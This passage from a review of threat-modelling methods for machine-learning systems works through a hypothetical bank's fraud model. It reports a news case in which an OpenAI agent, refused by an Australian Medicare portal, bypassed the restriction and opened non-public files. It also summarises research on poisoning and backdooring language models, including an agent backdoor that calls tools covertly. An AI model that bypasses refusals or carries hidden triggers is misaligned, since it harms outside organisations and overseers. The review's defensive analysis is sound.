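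The case study concerns a company that rents out self-driving cars. The car has three blocks: perception, location and the control system that decides speed and direction. Attackers can enter through perception or location and spread to control. The threats are denial of service, corrupted updates from suppliers, a terrorist group seeking notoriety and a criminal gang seeking data. The company can buy a firewall for €1,250, a module that protects the learned models for €300, and a package of patching, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning for €1,750. The law requires at least basic insurance, and the budget is €3,400.

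In the simulation, the company has a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year if it adds no new defences. The best choice is basic insurance, the model-protection module and the patching package, which cost €2,300 in total. With these, the company has a 5% chance of losing more than €59,520, and its chance of losing nothing rises from zero to 17%.

The budget ruled out 4 of the 16 possible combinations of defences and insurance. One of these, all three defences with basic insurance, would cost €3,450, which is €50 over the limit. A company that learned this would probably want to see the result with a slightly larger budget. Managers can change a price or a limit in the simulation and run it again, which is a practical advantage over a ranked list of paths.

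The large fall in losses comes mostly from the assumptions about how well the defences work. Without defences, a denial-of-service attack on the location block gets through it with an average probability of 0.90, then reaches control with probability 0.89, or 0.80 for both steps. With the patching package, these probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.02, or about 0.0008 for both. The parameters come from public sources and from two experts on the team, one in cybersecurity and one in financial planning. Some of the public figures only loosely match the parameters they are used for. For example, the assumed average of 32 denial-of-service attacks a year on one company is based on the number of organisations across the US transport sector that reported such attacks in 2022. The same choice of defences was best across a wide range of attitudes to risk, but that result doesn't test the assumed probabilities.

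### Chains of consequences

Spyderisk, a tool from the University of Southampton, uses rules about consequences rather than attackers' privileges. Senior and Taylor (2025) extended it to learned models in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*. The user draws the system, and the software looks for patterns of connected assets in which one problem causes another.

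In the main example, training data becomes incorrect, which makes the training algorithm unreliable. The algorithm then produces wrong parameters, which make the model unreliable and its predictions inaccurate. Spyderisk builds this chain automatically by connecting any two patterns when the consequence of one is the cause of the other. Checking the model before use can break the chain at the parameters.

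Spyderisk starts from estimates of how far the user can trust each component. It raises the likelihood of a problem whenever it finds a more likely cause, and stops when no likelihood rises further. The resulting chain of causes works the same way whether someone corrupted the data deliberately or by accident. At the bank, it would cover both a ring that files false reports and an investigator who mislabels payments by mistake. Senior and Taylor call this initial work. They show that the software forms such chains, but they don't compare its results with an analyst's.

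### What each approach needs to stay current

All four approaches save analysts the work of tracing paths, but people still have to maintain the information that the software uses.

| Approach | What the user enters | What needs updating |
|---|---|---|
| MulVAL extension | Where each model and its data are stored, who can write to them, and which attacks the model is vulnerable to | Facts when the network changes, and rules when new attacks appear |
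| ATAG | Agents, tools, connections and missing safeguards | Success rates for each new model version, and rules for new kinds of attack |
| Attack simulation | Blocks, links, probabilities, losses and prices | Probabilities and losses for every combination of defences |
| Spyderisk | A diagram, levels of trust and the severity of each consequence | The shared store of assets, threats and controls |

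Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that MulVAL, like every risk assessment tool, requires a lot of maintenance. The simulation by Camacho and colleagues probably requires the most. Their example car has only three blocks, but they specify 32 probability distributions for protection and 56 for losses to model corrupted supplier updates alone. They acknowledge that the modelling is intensive but think the stakes justify it, and they suggest that companies could share templates for common blocks.

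Several projects use language models to reduce this work. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes ATAG alongside Aurora, a 2024 system that turns reports about attackers into steps for planning software. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), language models write the rules and MulVAL does the reasoning. This could shorten the time between discovering an attack and having a rule for it. But MulVAL will apply a rule even if it is wrong, so a specialist would still have to check each one.

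Letting a language model draw the whole graph would be riskier. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs drawn by language models with graphs drawn by human experts. One model-drawn graph had the correct nodes but showed a path going directly from node 1 to node 9, missing the required step through node 6. A defender using that graph wouldn't see that a control at node 6 could stop the attack.

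*AgentLens* (2026) also tests the attack paths it finds. It traces paths through an agent from places where untrusted content can enter, such as an uploaded file, and ranks these paths. A language model then writes test attacks for each path, taking the agent's safeguards into account. A test can show that a suspected path works, but a failed test may only mean that the attack was badly written.

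At the bank, the routes in the graph would need updating less often than the probabilities along them. Monthly retraining does not alter the routes, because the label table still feeds the payment model afterwards. They change only when someone changes the network or the flow of data.

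## The view that analysis should start from failures and hazards

Spyderisk treats deliberate and accidental corruption of data alike, and safety engineers would apply that approach to the whole analysis. They start from the harm a system could do and work back to all its possible causes, of which attackers are only one.

Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that predicts each patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers added malicious records to the training data at a rate of 8%, and the dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. A hospital that merged two databases with different units could corrupt as many records by mistake and cause the same harm. A check on each dose before it reached the pharmacy would protect patients in either case.

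An analyst who looks only for attacks would miss the merged databases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes threat modelling as a branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm. Leveson (2020), a safety engineer at MIT, proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She concludes that security work should look beyond keeping intruders out, and that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. The imaginary bank's scoring service, for example, could run all year without a fault and still block hundreds of customers' rent payments.

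### Failures without an attacker

Siva Kumar and colleagues classify 11 attacks and 6 unintended failures in one scheme to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. For each attack, they record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and how much the attacker needs to know. They define an unintended failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The last column below applies the six unintended failures to the bank.

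| Failure | Example in the taxonomy | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Game-playing systems earn points in ways their designers didn't intend | An assistant rewarded for closing cases closes them unread |
| Side effects | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase in its path | The assistant freezes a whole account to stop one payment |
| Distributional shift | A system trained to avoid lava fails when the lava moves slightly | A model trained on domestic payments scores foreign ones |
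| Natural adversarial examples | A search for hard cases finds unaltered inputs that the system gets wrong | A house deposit looks like a thief emptying the account |
| Common corruption | Fog or a change in brightness reduces accuracy | Device data arrives with the wrong time zone |
| Incomplete testing | Testers study subtle changes to a stop sign and forget that wind can knock it down | Nobody tests the model with the device data missing |

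Reward hacking and side effects concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The payment model learns from labels, so these two problems apply only to the investigators' assistant, and only if the bank trains it with rewards.

Drift and feedback loops also matter in a working decision system. Drift is a gradual change in the distribution of the data the model handles. A feedback loop forms when a model's decisions shape its later training data. Suppose a bank records a blocked payment as fraud unless the customer complains. Some honest customers will pay another way instead of complaining, and the next model will learn from their mislabelled payments to block similar ones.

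A model can also give a confident but wrong output for an unfamiliar input. It scores every payment, and a payment unlike anything in its training data may get 0.03, the same score as an ordinary grocery bill. The bank can't tell the two apart from the score alone. Finally, staff may rely on a system too much. An investigator who has seen the assistant get 200 cases right may stop opening the files, so nobody catches its next mistake.

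An attacker can cause or exploit any of these. For example, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that draft guidance from the US medical regulator, the FDA, lists drift among the machine learning risks open to cyber threats.

Microsoft didn't use the joint scheme in all its security work. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) used the taxonomy as the basis for a guide to rating the severity of reported flaws, but kept only the malicious failures. A report that the bank's model had drifted would get no rating under the guide, however many customers the drift affected. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announces a later taxonomy meant to help both security professionals and machine learning engineers design for safety and security.

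### From losses to causes

Lists of failures have the same weakness as lists of attacks, since an analyst can miss whatever isn't on them. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) derives failures from the way people and software control a system. In conference slides, Leveson sets out the assumptions that justify analysing parts separately, including that a part behaves the same alone as in the whole and that feedback loops don't affect the part. She argues that these assumptions no longer hold for highly automated, interconnected systems. The second assumption fails for the payment model, because its decisions affect what it learns next.

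*RL-STPA* (2026) explains that, under STPA, accidents result from inadequate control rather than from a chain of component failures. William Young and Leveson extended the method to attacks as STPA-Sec. The bank could apply it in five steps.

**Losses.** The analysts first list the outcomes the bank cannot accept. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that these can include losses of assets, fairness or reputation. The bank lists stolen money, customers who can't pay for essentials, and worse treatment of some customer groups.

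A hazard is a state in which no loss has happened yet but one could. For example, the bank's system may have approved a payment the customer didn't make, be holding up a payment the customer needs, or be using a model that no longer fits current payments. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the model must fit current payments", and add what the bank must do if it isn't met.

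Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom. The bank's risk committee sets the blocking threshold and approves models. The model team trains and releases them, the scoring service approves or blocks payments, and investigators can lift a block. For each command, the analysts look for feedback to the controller about what happened. They find that the committee hears about wrongly blocked payments only once a quarter, which a data-flow diagram of the same people and programs might not reveal.

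**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then consider how each command could lead to a hazard. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways this can happen, and the table applies them to the bank.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The service doesn't block a thief's payment |
| Incorrect | The service blocks a customer's rent |
| Mistimed | The block arrives after the money has left |
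| Wrong order | The team releases a model before evaluating it |
| Too long | A block remains after an investigator has cleared the payment |
| Stopped too soon | An investigator unblocks a stolen account before the customer changes the password |

Finally, analysts list the reasons each unsafe action might happen, putting attacks and other causes on the same list. The service might fail to block a thief's payment because the thief evaded the model, a fraud ring poisoned the labels, spending habits changed, or someone raised the threshold by mistake.

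Studying the feedback can also expose a cause that involves neither an attack nor a broken part. The bank trains its model at the start of each month and treats unreported payments as legitimate. Suppose 100 frauds get through in the last week of a month, and customers have reported only 30 of them when training begins. The bank then trains the next model to treat payments like the other 70 as legitimate. It could leave payments out of training until they are six weeks old, but the model would be less current. Waiting six weeks would also hinder thieves who target customers who seldom check their accounts. None of the 75 STRIDE checks described earlier concerns how quickly honest customers report fraud.

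The method takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them.

### One tree for attacks and failures

Engineers who prefer diagrams with numbers can combine a fault tree with an attack tree. Fault trees date from 1961, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). The combined tree, called an attack-fault tree, has a single root, which is the failure of the system. Each leaf is either an attacker's step or an accidental failure, and the nodes in between are the usual AND and OR gates.

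*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) uses a bank robbery as an example. The robbers need the alarm disabled and the vault open. They can hack the alarm or rely on a power cut, which they may cause or which may happen by chance. They can crack the vault or find that someone has left it open. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives each attack step a cost and each accidental failure a probability, then finds the attacker's best trade-offs between cost and probability of success.

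The payment system has a similar weakness if the model relies on device data to notice that a payment comes from an unfamiliar phone. Suppose a large payment from a stolen account passes only when that data is missing. These figures are invented:

- Stealing an account costs the thief €3,000.
- The supplier's feed is down by accident 2% of the time.
- Knocking out the feed deliberately costs €10,000.

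The root is an AND of the stolen account and the missing data. The missing data is an OR of the accident and the attack. A thief who only steals an account and pays at a random moment spends €3,000 and succeeds with probability 0.02. A thief who also disables the feed spends €13,000 and is certain to succeed. An ordinary attack tree would show only the €13,000 route, while a fault tree would show only that the feed is down 2% of the time.

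The certainty comes from the model's simplifying assumption that an attack step always works once the attacker has spent the required resources. To represent an unreliable step, the analyst joins it to a chance event under an AND gate. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg applied the method to an oil pipeline. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) uses trees that also include defences.

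### What recent analyses of AI systems found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply STPA or STPA-Sec to systems with learned models. Mitra and colleagues, Carlucci and colleagues, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (all discussed below) do not also report a STRIDE analysis of the systems they study, so what STRIDE would have missed is a matter of judgement.

Mitra and colleagues studied medical devices that take readings from other manufacturers' equipment. They had earlier examined 15 such devices by hand and judged that an attacker could feed false data to 11 of them, often through a connected camera, meter or phone. For one system that recommends insulin doses, they used their STPA-Sec tool to trace a path from a weakness in the patient's home network to a false glucose reading, then to a wrong prediction and too much insulin. An attacker could follow this path without breaking into the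 device that runs the model.

STRIDE would probably have shown that someone could tamper with the reading. STPA-Sec also traces the path from the false reading to the patient, which helps a manufacturer judge how serious the weakness is. But the team chose the harm and the unsafe action in advance and used a language model to write the steps between them, so an analyst would still have to check each step.

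Reports of problems in use also support looking beyond attacks. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 adverse events involving devices with learned models between 2015 and 2024. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. The reports rarely establish the root cause, so the learned model may not have been at fault.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. It uses STPA and two related methods instead of fault trees and FMEA because harm can arise from the way parts interact even when no single part fails. Gradual loss of control may also have no clear triggering event to put in a tree.

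They based their model on laws and on safety frameworks and reports that leading AI developers have published. From these they identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents specify access controls and monitoring in some detail, but leave four duties without a named holder:

- looking after the policy on who gets access;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter;
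- pausing or restricting an agent;
- reporting incidents.

The documents also name someone who can widen an agent's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it. STRIDE would be unlikely to reveal either gap, because a data-flow diagram has no symbol for an unassigned duty. The bank could have the same problem if its staff know who may release a new model but not who may withdraw one outside working hours.

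Carlucci and colleagues stress that these gaps are in public documents and that the companies may have filled them internally. They also say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Their results are therefore one defensible reading and do not test the method's accuracy.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models to carry out hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, results that come from different versions of the model, a report emailed with errors unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. STRIDE would probably have led an analyst to the tampering, and perhaps to the missing log under repudiation. It has no obvious category for a report sent too early, which an analyst using STPA would list as an unsafe control action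 because of its timing.

### The agent and the Medicare portal

All the methods described so far distinguish attackers from the system they attack, but an AI agent can be part of one organisation's system and an intruder in another's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

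BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the portal refused the agent's request, the agent bypassed the restriction and opened files that were not public. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend".

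Ordinary threat modelling covers the portal's side of this well. To Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the agent was an outside party sending requests across a trust boundary. An analyst using STRIDE would record elevation of privilege and information disclosure, and would recommend stronger access controls whatever the agent's purpose. An attack tree would show the same route, but the analysts who drew it might have underestimated how likely anyone was to take it, because they usually picture an attacker who wants something valuable enough to justify the cost and the risk of prison.

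On OpenAI's side, the agent would be a process inside the company's boundary and the portal would be an outside party. Analysts usually look for what outsiders could do to the process, so they could easily overlook what the process might do to outsiders. Software such as MulVAL would trace the route only if someone entered the agent as an attacker. ASTRIDE includes unsafe use of tools, but as something an attacker induces.

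Methods based on failure are also hard to apply to the reports. A fault tree needs a failed part, but the reports describe an agent that kept working towards its task. The closest match in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy is a side effect, in which a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing a goal.

The event is easier to classify in STPA, where the unsafe control action is the agent's continued attempts to gain access after a refusal, whether or not it intended harm or contained a fault. The analysts would then look for missing constraints and feedback. According to BOL News, OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, through a general email inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. An analyst might therefore require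 that an agent stop when a site refuses it, that a supervisor see such refusals promptly, and that the company know whom to warn.

Fitting a method to a known event is easier than predicting one, and STPA would have helped only if its users had counted harm to other organisations as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues, for instance, drew their system boundary around the AI company and discussed harm to society only in passing.

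### The opponent who waits for a failure

Security specialists object that hazard analysis gives too little weight to deliberate attackers. A safety engineer may accept a failure because it is rare, but an attacker can create the conditions for it, as Hernan and colleagues observed, or wait for it to happen by itself.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg shows by example that observing faults before acting can lower the cost of an attack. The system has two components, and disabling either is enough for the attack to succeed. Each component goes down only if it develops a fault, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who must choose before seeing any faults has to attack both components, at a cost of 20, to succeed with probability 0.75. An attacker who sees the faults first attacks only one faulty component, and succeeds with the same probability at a cost of at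 most 10 and 7.5 on average.

At the bank, a thief who can tell when the device data is missing can steal an account and wait for the next outage. If the account stays usable until then, the attack costs the thief €3,000 instead of €13,000. The 2% then affects only how long the thief has to wait.

Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that this is an argument against relying on probabilities, which STPA doesn't require. *RL-STPA* describes the method as a worst-case analysis, so an analyst can't dismiss the outage as rare. *SAFE and Secure* presents another method, which combines the usual categories of error with a model of what an adversary can do. The method separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so the bank would analyse the effect of missing device data once, then consider both accidents and thieves as causes.

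The reply is convincing about rare conditions but less convincing about finding attacks. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compares the methods directly, though on a ship rather than a learned model. It finds that STPA-Sec has no threat model to help analysts identify new causes, and recommends using the threats found with STRIDE as an input. The bank's analysts included evasion and poisoning among the causes because they already knew about them.

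STPA-Sec can also miss attacks that don't lead to an unsafe action. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites researchers who found that it can overlook essential security issues and advised combining it with threat models based on data flows. For example, someone could use membership inference on a joint model to learn that a neighbour was a fraud victim, which harms the neighbour without causing a wrong payment decision. The bank's list of losses covers money, access to payments and fairness, so its analysts would have no reason to look for this attack unless they added privacy to the list or also worked through the data-flow diagram.

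## Does dependence on data defeat the analysis?

Data-flow diagrams, attack trees and attack graphs all divide a system into parts, which analysts examine separately before combining the results. A learned model mixes the effects of all the data it learned from, so analysts cannot separately examine the part of the bank's model that came from the device-data supplier. Sceptics argue that part-by-part methods will therefore miss some attacks on such a model and misjudge the likelihood of others.

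The point comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers who were worried about maintenance costs rather than attackers. The paper calls the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, the model may come to weigh all its other inputs differently. Adding or removing an input or changing a training setting can have the same effect.

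They also found that dependencies on data are harder to trace than dependencies between pieces of code. Compilers and similar tools can identify which programs use which code, but few tools do this for data. Suppose the team that sets credit limits at the bank has started reading payment scores from a log without telling anyone. A customer who learns to keep those scores low now also gets a higher credit limit, and the diagram doesn't show why. An analyst can correct this by finding the dependency and adding an arrow for it, but no extra arrow would show how the model weighs one source against another.

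### Delay, suppliers, feedback and retraining

Poisoned data can cause harm long after it arrives. Suppose the criminal ring starts sending its harmless late-night payments in January and empties the stolen accounts in June. By then the bank has trained five models on the pattern. Going back to May's model would not help, because it learned the pattern too, and the bank may already have deleted the logs that show how the ring opened its accounts. An attack tree can put the steps in order, but it doesn't show that the bank had five months to notice the attack, or how far back it would have to go for a clean model.

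The delay disappears with some newer models. A tabular foundation model comes already trained and reads a table of labelled examples each time it makes a prediction. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, points out that if staff or customers keep adding to that table, a false row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. A bank using such a model would not have months to notice the attack and might find no trace of it later.

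The supplier poses a different difficulty because the bank can draw it as a rectangle but can't see inside it. Mauri and Damiani warn that a substantial part of what an attacker could target may be outside the control of the organisation using the model. Even an honest improvement by the supplier can do damage. Suppose its risk rating for one brand of phone has always been too high, and the bank's model has learned to discount it. If the supplier corrects the rating, the model will still discount it and start to approve thefts made from those phones. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem without an attacker in mind, but a thief with access to the supplier's system could cause it on purpose, and the bank would see no difference between the two.

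The bank's own decisions also shape what its next model learns. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) built an attack on this feedback in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Their attacker cannot set labels, because the bank does that, but can profit from the bank's mistakes:

1. Malware on the victims' devices records how they usually spend.
2. The attacker trains a stand-in for the bank's model and uses it to test possible thefts, lowering the amount until the stand-in accepts the payment.
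3. The attacker sends the payment. If the bank's real model accepts it too, the bank stores it as legitimate.
4. The bank retrains on its stored payments, and the attacker tries larger amounts.

The researchers tested the attack on real transfers from an Italian bank, with artificial frauds added and 30 customers as victims. When the attacker had little or no knowledge of the system, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of the attacks. The attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. However, the attacker needed a set of real bank transfers to train the stand-in model, which the researchers admit is hard to get.

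An attack tree can't contain a loop, so an analyst has to write out each month as a separate step. Suppose a theft gets past the imaginary bank's model with probability 0.4 in the first month. After each success, the retrained model is more lenient, so a similar theft gets through with probability 0.6 in the second month and 0.7 in the third. The thief succeeds three times running with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168. An analyst who used 0.4 for every month would get 0.064.

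Some feedback runs through other organisations. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose trading models affect each other through the market. Similarly, if a rival bank improves its fraud model, thieves may move to this bank, changing its next training set even though nobody has altered anything on its diagram.

Retraining makes parts of last month's analysis out of date. A new model may be more accurate overall but still give a familiar kind of fraud a score of 0.87, which the bank's rule lets through. Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may no longer be valid once the model has learned from new data. The thief's stand-in, built from last month's decisions, also goes out of date. In the Italian experiment, the attacker who knew nothing about the bank's retraining schedule had to guess one, and updated the stand-in every two weeks.

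### Two models and one poisoned feed

Suppose the bank adds a second model and lets a payment through only if both approve it. Each model misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of frauds.

Now suppose both models read the same device data, and someone has poisoned it so that both miss every fraud from certain phones. Out of 1,000 frauds, 50 come from those phones. Each model still misses 10% of all frauds, so it also misses 50 of the other 950, or 5.26%. If these remaining errors are independent, both models miss 950 × 0.0526², or about 2.6, of the 950. In total, both miss about 53 frauds in 1,000, or 5.3%, which is more than five times the first estimate. Testing either model alone would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

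The calculation also shows which control is worth buying.

| Situation | Frauds per 1,000 that get through |
|---|---|
| Two models with independent errors | 10 |
| Two models that share the poisoned feed | 53 |
| A third model added, reading the same feed | 50 |
| Each model's other errors halved | 51 |
| The feed cleaned, so that those phones are like any others | 3 |

Sculley and colleagues make the same point about combined models in general. Combining models often works well because they make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the whole system worse if its remaining mistakes overlap more with those of the others.

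An attack tree gives the right answer here if the analyst draws the feed as a single leaf under both models. But it is hard to know that both depend on it, and how heavily. The bank can look for signs of this by counting the past frauds that both models missed. If it finds 53 in 1,000 instead of 10, the models have something in common. The count would not reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

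### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

To estimate the cost of the poisoning route, the analyst has to know how many false records the attacker must plant. Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, so poisoning a larger training set would take more false records and cost more.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added documents to that text in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. Those 250 documents made up only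 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

This changes how an analyst should price a leaf. Suppose it costs the ring €2 to plant one payment, and the bank trains on 10 million payments. If the ring needs 0.1% of the training set, it must plant 10,000 payments, which costs €20,000. If it needs a fixed 250 payments, it pays €500. Doubling the training data would double the first cost but leave the second unchanged. If the number needed is fixed, collecting more data would be no defence, and an analyst who priced the leaf by share of the training set would greatly overestimate the cost of poisoning.

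Planting data can also be cheap. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, for about $60. That price applies to data gathered from the open web, and a ring that has to open bank accounts would pay more for each record.

Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 training runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and did so commonly only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The number needed also depends on the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten separate strings, all of which had to be present.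 With ten strings, most runs missed the study's target even with 10,000 poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not find out whether a backdoor planted at the start survives later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. A bank that trains each new model only on recent payments has a related advantage, since poisoned records eventually become too old to include.

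These results are even harder to apply to the payment model, which learns from tables of numbers. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a theory of why the required number stays nearly constant, but it depends on the model learning its own features from raw data. If the poisoned share of the data falls to a sixteenth of its original value, the attacker needs a trigger twice as strong against a model that learns its features, but four times as strong against one that doesn't. Engineers design most of the bank's features, so its model may be harder to poison. However, the theory describes a single artificial neuron, which is much simpler than a working fraud detector.

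Alparslan's experiments with tabular data suggest that one well-placed record can matter more than hundreds of others. He took 30 public datasets and chose records that a model classified correctly. For each record, he replaced one training row with a mislabelled copy of that record. The training sets had at most 2,400 rows.

| Model | How it works | Predictions changed by one false copy |
|---|---|---|
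| Random forest | Combines many separately built decision trees | 98.7% |
| CatBoost | Builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the last | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted inputs | 1.8% |
| Two tabular foundation models | Read the labelled table at prediction time | 53% and 65% |

Three false copies changed almost every targeted prediction of the two foundation models but hardly affected their performance on the remaining test rows, so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

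For the payment tree, the difficulty of poisoning therefore depends on the type of model and on how exactly the thief can predict the payment that will later need to pass. A thief would struggle to plant an exact copy because, as Paladini and colleagues note, an attacker controls little more than the amount and timing of a payment, and the bank calculates the model's other inputs from the customer's history. In Alparslan's tests, one false copy never changed the foundation models' prediction for a record that had a genuine duplicate in the table. A bank with millions of ordinary payments probably has many near-duplicates, which might give some protection.

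Reassuring results need the same care. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a backdoor in 10 of 2,000 rows of network-traffic data succeeded 96% of the time against one foundation model and 99.7% against another. It never succeeded against XGBoost, a tree-based method that some fraud detectors use, but the researchers had trained XGBoost on clean data, so this result is not evidence that it resists poisoning.

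*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) observes that most researchers have developed their attacks against static systems, whereas a bank handles a continuous stream of payments and limits what an attacker can change. For now, the bank would do best to poison copies of its own training set, measure how many false payments an attack needs to succeed, and enter the result in the attack tree as a range.

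### Provenance, shared leaves and repeated analysis

Defenders of the methods reply that analysts don't need to break the model into parts. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat the dataset as an asset whose components include labels and records of where the data came from. They then trace an attacker's power from one asset to the next, and that power usually weakens along the way. Someone who can rewrite the supplier's device data can add to the bank's inputs and influence every score through them. The analyst can establish this without knowing how the model weighs the device data.

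They have a similar answer for suppliers that nobody can inspect. The analyst writes down what the bank is assuming and why. One assumption might be that the supplier checks each change to its ratings and reports any break-in within a day. If the bank later learns that the supplier checked nothing, it will know which of its conclusions to throw out.

Provenance records would let the bank do the tracing, removal and rollback that Marshall and colleagues ask about. But they don't show that a data record is trustworthy, and software that searches for unusual records may not help either. *CatBack* (2025) tested two popular detectors on tables containing a backdoor. In one dataset with 520 poisoned rows, one detector found none and the other found 94, but with so many false alarms that its result was almost useless. The thefts in the Italian experiment would also be hard to spot, because the attacker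 modelled them on the victim's habits.

To find shared leaves, the bank could use the kind of tool that Sculley and colleagues recommend. Engineers label each data source and feature, and the software checks that it can trace every dependency. A trace from the device data would lead to both fraud models and, if the credit team had registered its use of the scores, to the credit limits. The analyst would then draw the device data once, above everything that relies on it. The rules that Bitton and colleagues wrote to link data with models could automate part of this. But the trace can't follow data beyond the bank, so if two suppliers buy their data from the same phone company, the bank will treat them as separate sources.

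Sculley and colleagues also advise teams to retrain the model without each input in turn and drop the inputs that add little. They meant this to reduce maintenance, but it also improves security, because attackers can't poison the model through a feed the bank no longer uses.

Feedback needs some data that the model hasn't influenced. The bank could have investigators check a random sample of approved payments every month, so that some labels depend neither on the model nor on customers' reports. Paladini and colleagues instead trained their detectors on artificial frauds that imitated the attacker's. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise cut the average theft by 32% to 96%, though one type of detector benefited less. The training also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%.

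The last reply is to repeat the analysis when something changes. The analysts would redraw the diagram only for a new supplier, feature or user of the scores. After each retraining, they would only repeat the tests behind the numbers, by trying the known evasions on the new model, resetting the threshold using payments it hasn't seen, and recounting the frauds both models miss. This is manageable for one or two models, but Sculley and colleagues note that a mature system may run dozens or hundreds.

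Retraining triggers the tests, but a model that reads a live table isn't retrained, so the bank would have to check the table before every prediction. Alparslan found that a search for exact duplicates caught all his false copies and flagged about 2% of rows when there was no attack. The search would miss a false record that was similar to another but not identical.

These replies largely answer the complaint that the methods can't represent data, because an analyst can draw sources, delays and even feedback if someone knows they exist. They help less with the numbers, because the analyst still has to measure how strongly each source affects the model, and the result may change with the next training run.

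### A trial that could settle the matter

A bank could test the replies on its own past payments. One group of analysts would work from an ordinary data-flow diagram, and another would also have provenance records, traced dependencies and the results of tests after each retraining. Both groups would list possible poisoning attacks on the model and estimate how many false records each attack would need and how likely it was to work. A separate team would then plant false records in a copy of the payment history, retrain the model every month for a year, and measure the effects.

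If the second group found more of the planted routes, and its estimates stayed within their stated ranges from one model to the next, dependence on data would make the analysis harder but would not defeat it. If the estimates fell outside those ranges after each retraining, even though the diagram had not changed, the bank could still use its trees to find routes, but not to decide which to block first. The team should also repeat the trial with 100,000, 1 million and 10 million payments to see whether the number of false records an attacker needs stays nearly constant for a payment model, as it did for language models, or grows with the training set.

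## Can the likelihoods be trusted?

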